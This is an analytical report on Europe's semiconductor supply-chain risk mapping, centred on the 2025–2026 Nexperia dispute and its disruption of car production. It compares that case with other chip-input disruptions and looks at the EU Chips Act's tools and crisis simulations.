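Other companies make equivalent diodes and transistors, and carmakers were already buying some of them. But ACEA, the European carmakers' association, warned in October that approving new suppliers for particular parts and building up production would take several months, while stocks would last only a few weeks. Without one two-cent transistor, a control unit doesn't work and the car can't leave the factory. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico at the end of October and cut production in the United States and Canada.

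China eased its restrictions in early November, after talks between the American and Chinese presidents, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. But in late October Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant, saying the Chinese unit was not paying as agreed. Even if China let packaged chips out, the plant would soon have few European wafers left to package. In December Honda announced stoppages at plants in Japan and China.

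The European Commission took its figure of €5 billion in lost output from a magazine article rather than calculating it, so the figure is only a rough guide. If it's about right, a few weeks of interrupted deliveries cost more than twice Nexperia's annual revenue.

### The dispute in 2026

Nexperia's Chinese business began looking for other sources of transistor wafers in the last quarter of 2025. By September 2026 it had gradually rebuilt a supply chain in China and resumed work at Dongguan, according to Yicai Global. The account comes from a manager on one side of the dispute, but it is plausible. China has more capacity for power and discrete chips than any other country, so a Chinese packaging plant had a good chance of finding replacement wafers nearby.

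Nexperia's headquarters gives a different account of the same events. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants. It accuses them of setting up a competing supply chain in China and disrupting its business.

On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber imposed further interim measures, including an order to withdraw certain claims in Chinese courts, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reports that by 16 November Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70% since the start of the year.

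Nexperia may be split up. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials overseeing the company are looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake. The officials deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations. If the European and Chinese operations do separate, the European side will need more packaging capacity elsewhere, perhaps at Nexperia's existing plants in Malaysia and the Philippines.

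### Why a map of advanced fabs would have missed it

A map centred on leading-edge factories would have given reassuring answers to nearly every question about Nexperia:

| Question | Answer on a map of advanced fabs | What mattered in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips made? | Hamburg and Manchester | Dongguan packaged most of them |
| How concentrated is the market? | Several companies make diodes and transistors | Many customers had approved only Nexperia for a particular part |
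| How hard is it to enter? | Fairly easy | A new supplier needed months, and stocks covered weeks |
| What type of technology is it? | Old, with no advanced node | A car can't work without it |
| Who controls the supplier? | A Dutch company | A Chinese owner, a Dutch court and officials in three capitals |

Subsidies for advanced fabs would not have helped either. The Dresden fab of TSMC and its partners, due to start production in late 2027, will make logic chips, so it couldn't have replaced Nexperia's diodes even if it had already opened.

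The EU's trade-based map came closer, because it counts chips packaged in China as Chinese and had rated diodes as a medium risk. Cerutti and Nardo noted in 2023 that companies usually put packaging plants in countries with low wages. An official who combined these facts could have worked out that Europe depended on Chinese packaging for simple chips. But customs data don't include company names, so the official couldn't have known that one plant handled most of Nexperia's output or that the company's owner would come into conflict with the Dutch government.

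The 2023 Chips Act might have provided better information about the company, since it already required member states to identify key market actors. In its evaluation, the European Commission found that several states had not submitted complete lists because they had trouble getting information about individual companies. Businesses had also rarely used the alert system for reporting disruptions.

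Once deliveries stopped, the EU had few tools. It never declared a crisis. According to the evaluation, some disruptions fell outside the Act because they affected sectors it does not list as critical. The list includes transport but not car manufacturing. Instead, the Commission set up a small task force of experts from eight member states, since coordinating all 27 would have taken too long. Of the Act's three emergency measures, only compulsory requests for information were fully ready. Common purchasing still needed preparation. Priority orders would have been useless against a plant in Dongguan, and the factories that might have to accept them won't be running until 2028.

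### Different ways of being wrong

The five disruptions exposed different weaknesses, which need different remedies:

| Disruption | Would a map have flagged it? | Did chip users run short? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's licences | Yes, especially photoresist | No | Hydrogen fluoride was easier to replace than expected |
| Car chips | Yes, but not the timing | Yes, for about two years | Sudden changes in demand |
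| Neon | Only with data on gas purifiers | No | Missing suppliers, and easier substitution |
| Gallium and germanium | Yes, from 2011 | Briefly, if at all | Governments did little with the warning |
| Nexperia | Only as diodes from China | Yes, for weeks or months | Packaging was outside the main scope |

The wrong scope is the easiest fault in a map to fix, because officials can add rows. Several people the Commission consulted for its evaluation had complained that the Chips Act concentrated on front-end fabs and overlooked packaging, power modules and circuit boards. But every extra row takes time to research. Before October 2025, an official would have needed a good reason to study two-cent diodes rather than any of the other cheap parts whose shortage can halt car production.

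Gaps in the data on lower-tier suppliers are harder to fill. A chipmaker knows who delivers its neon but may not know which steelworks produced the crude gas, so governments would have to ask the companies that purify it.

Estimates of replacement time can be too long or too short. They usually come from normal years, when a fab has no reason to hurry. In an emergency, it can assign more engineers to qualification and accept somewhat more risk, which may be why South Korean companies replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride so quickly. The time needed to replace Nexperia's chips, by contrast, seems to have been underestimated. Every distributor listed equivalents, but a carmaker still had to approve each one for each part, and had only weeks to do it.

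A structural map could not have predicted the timing of the car chip shortage, but it could have helped officials judge how long the shortage might last, because a new fab typically takes two to five years to build and ramp up production. Warning of a shortage can make it worse if worried companies order more chips than they need. The Commission did not share most of its monitoring results with industry, partly because it feared this would happen.

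### What past cases cannot prove

These five cases are well known because something went wrong, or nearly did. Concentrated inputs that arrive on time for 20 years are rarely written about, so past disruptions can't show how often a map would have produced a false alarm.

Judging a map requires counting the inputs that were not disrupted as well as those that were. Suppose a map covers 400 inputs and flags 50 of them as risky, and over the next few years five inputs are disrupted, three of them flagged. Then 3 of the 50 flagged inputs were disrupted, or 6%, compared with 2 of the other 350, or 0.6%. Flagged inputs were about ten times as likely to be disrupted, so the map would have been very useful even though it missed two of the five disruptions. Nobody can do this calculation for the real cases, because no government published such a list in 2018 and then recorded which inputs were disrupted.

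Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were, because anyone mapping neon supply today already knows to ask about Mariupol. A good warning can look wrong if companies act on it and the disruption is then milder. Chipmakers reduced their dependence on Ukrainian neon after prices rose in 2014, which probably made the 2022 disruption less serious.

The costs are also hard to compare, because the €100 billion for the car chip shortage and the €5 billion for Nexperia are estimates of lost business, while the 20% for gallium and germanium is a price increase. None of these figures measures how much a government would have saved by acting on a map, since carmakers might have ignored advice to hold more stock.

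### Simulating the next shortage

A simulation avoids some of these problems because officials don't know how it will end. In November 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on exports of gallium and germanium would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion. A few weeks later, China announced a ban on sales of both metals to the United States. The ban didn't cleanly test the estimate, because China kept selling to other countries and some of that metal could reach American buyers indirectly.

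The EU's November 2025 exercise used a fictional disruption at the main chipmaking hubs to test people and procedures, not a numerical model. The European Commission ran it with a group of four institutes led by Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, whose *Rehearsing the EU’s Response to Semiconductor Supply Disruptions* (2025) describes the several months of preparation. Officials examined the effects on critical sectors such as energy, health and defence, and discussed which of the Chips Act's emergency measures might help.

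The Commission reports that members of the European Semiconductor Board responded "proactively and cooperatively" in the exercise. That is encouraging, but cooperation is easier in an exercise, where no country has to give up any chips. The published accounts give no estimate of lost production and don't compare different responses, so the exercise can't show which measure would have worked best. A stress test would start with numbers, remove a supplier and calculate who runs short and when. The supply-chain platform in the 2026 proposal could do this with companies' own data.

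The choice of scenario also matters. Most people expect trouble in large manufacturing hubs. In a separate Institut Montaigne survey on risks to Europe's chip supply up to 2031, respondents rated a conflict in the Taiwan Strait the most dangerous, at 8.20. Export controls on raw materials and chemicals scored 7.96, those on chipmaking equipment and related technology 7.47, and those on chips, including older types, 7.15. The ranking seems sensible if it reflects how bad each event would be, but it is less convincing as a forecast, since the dispute that was stopping car factories in autumn 2025 involved some of the oldest chips on the market.

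The European Commission plans to use the exercise in a blueprint for managing chip crises, due by the second quarter of 2027 under its 2026 proposal. A harder exercise would start with one obscure packaging plant and give officials only the information they had on 1 October 2025. Before stocks ran out, they would have to find out which factories needed the plant's chips.
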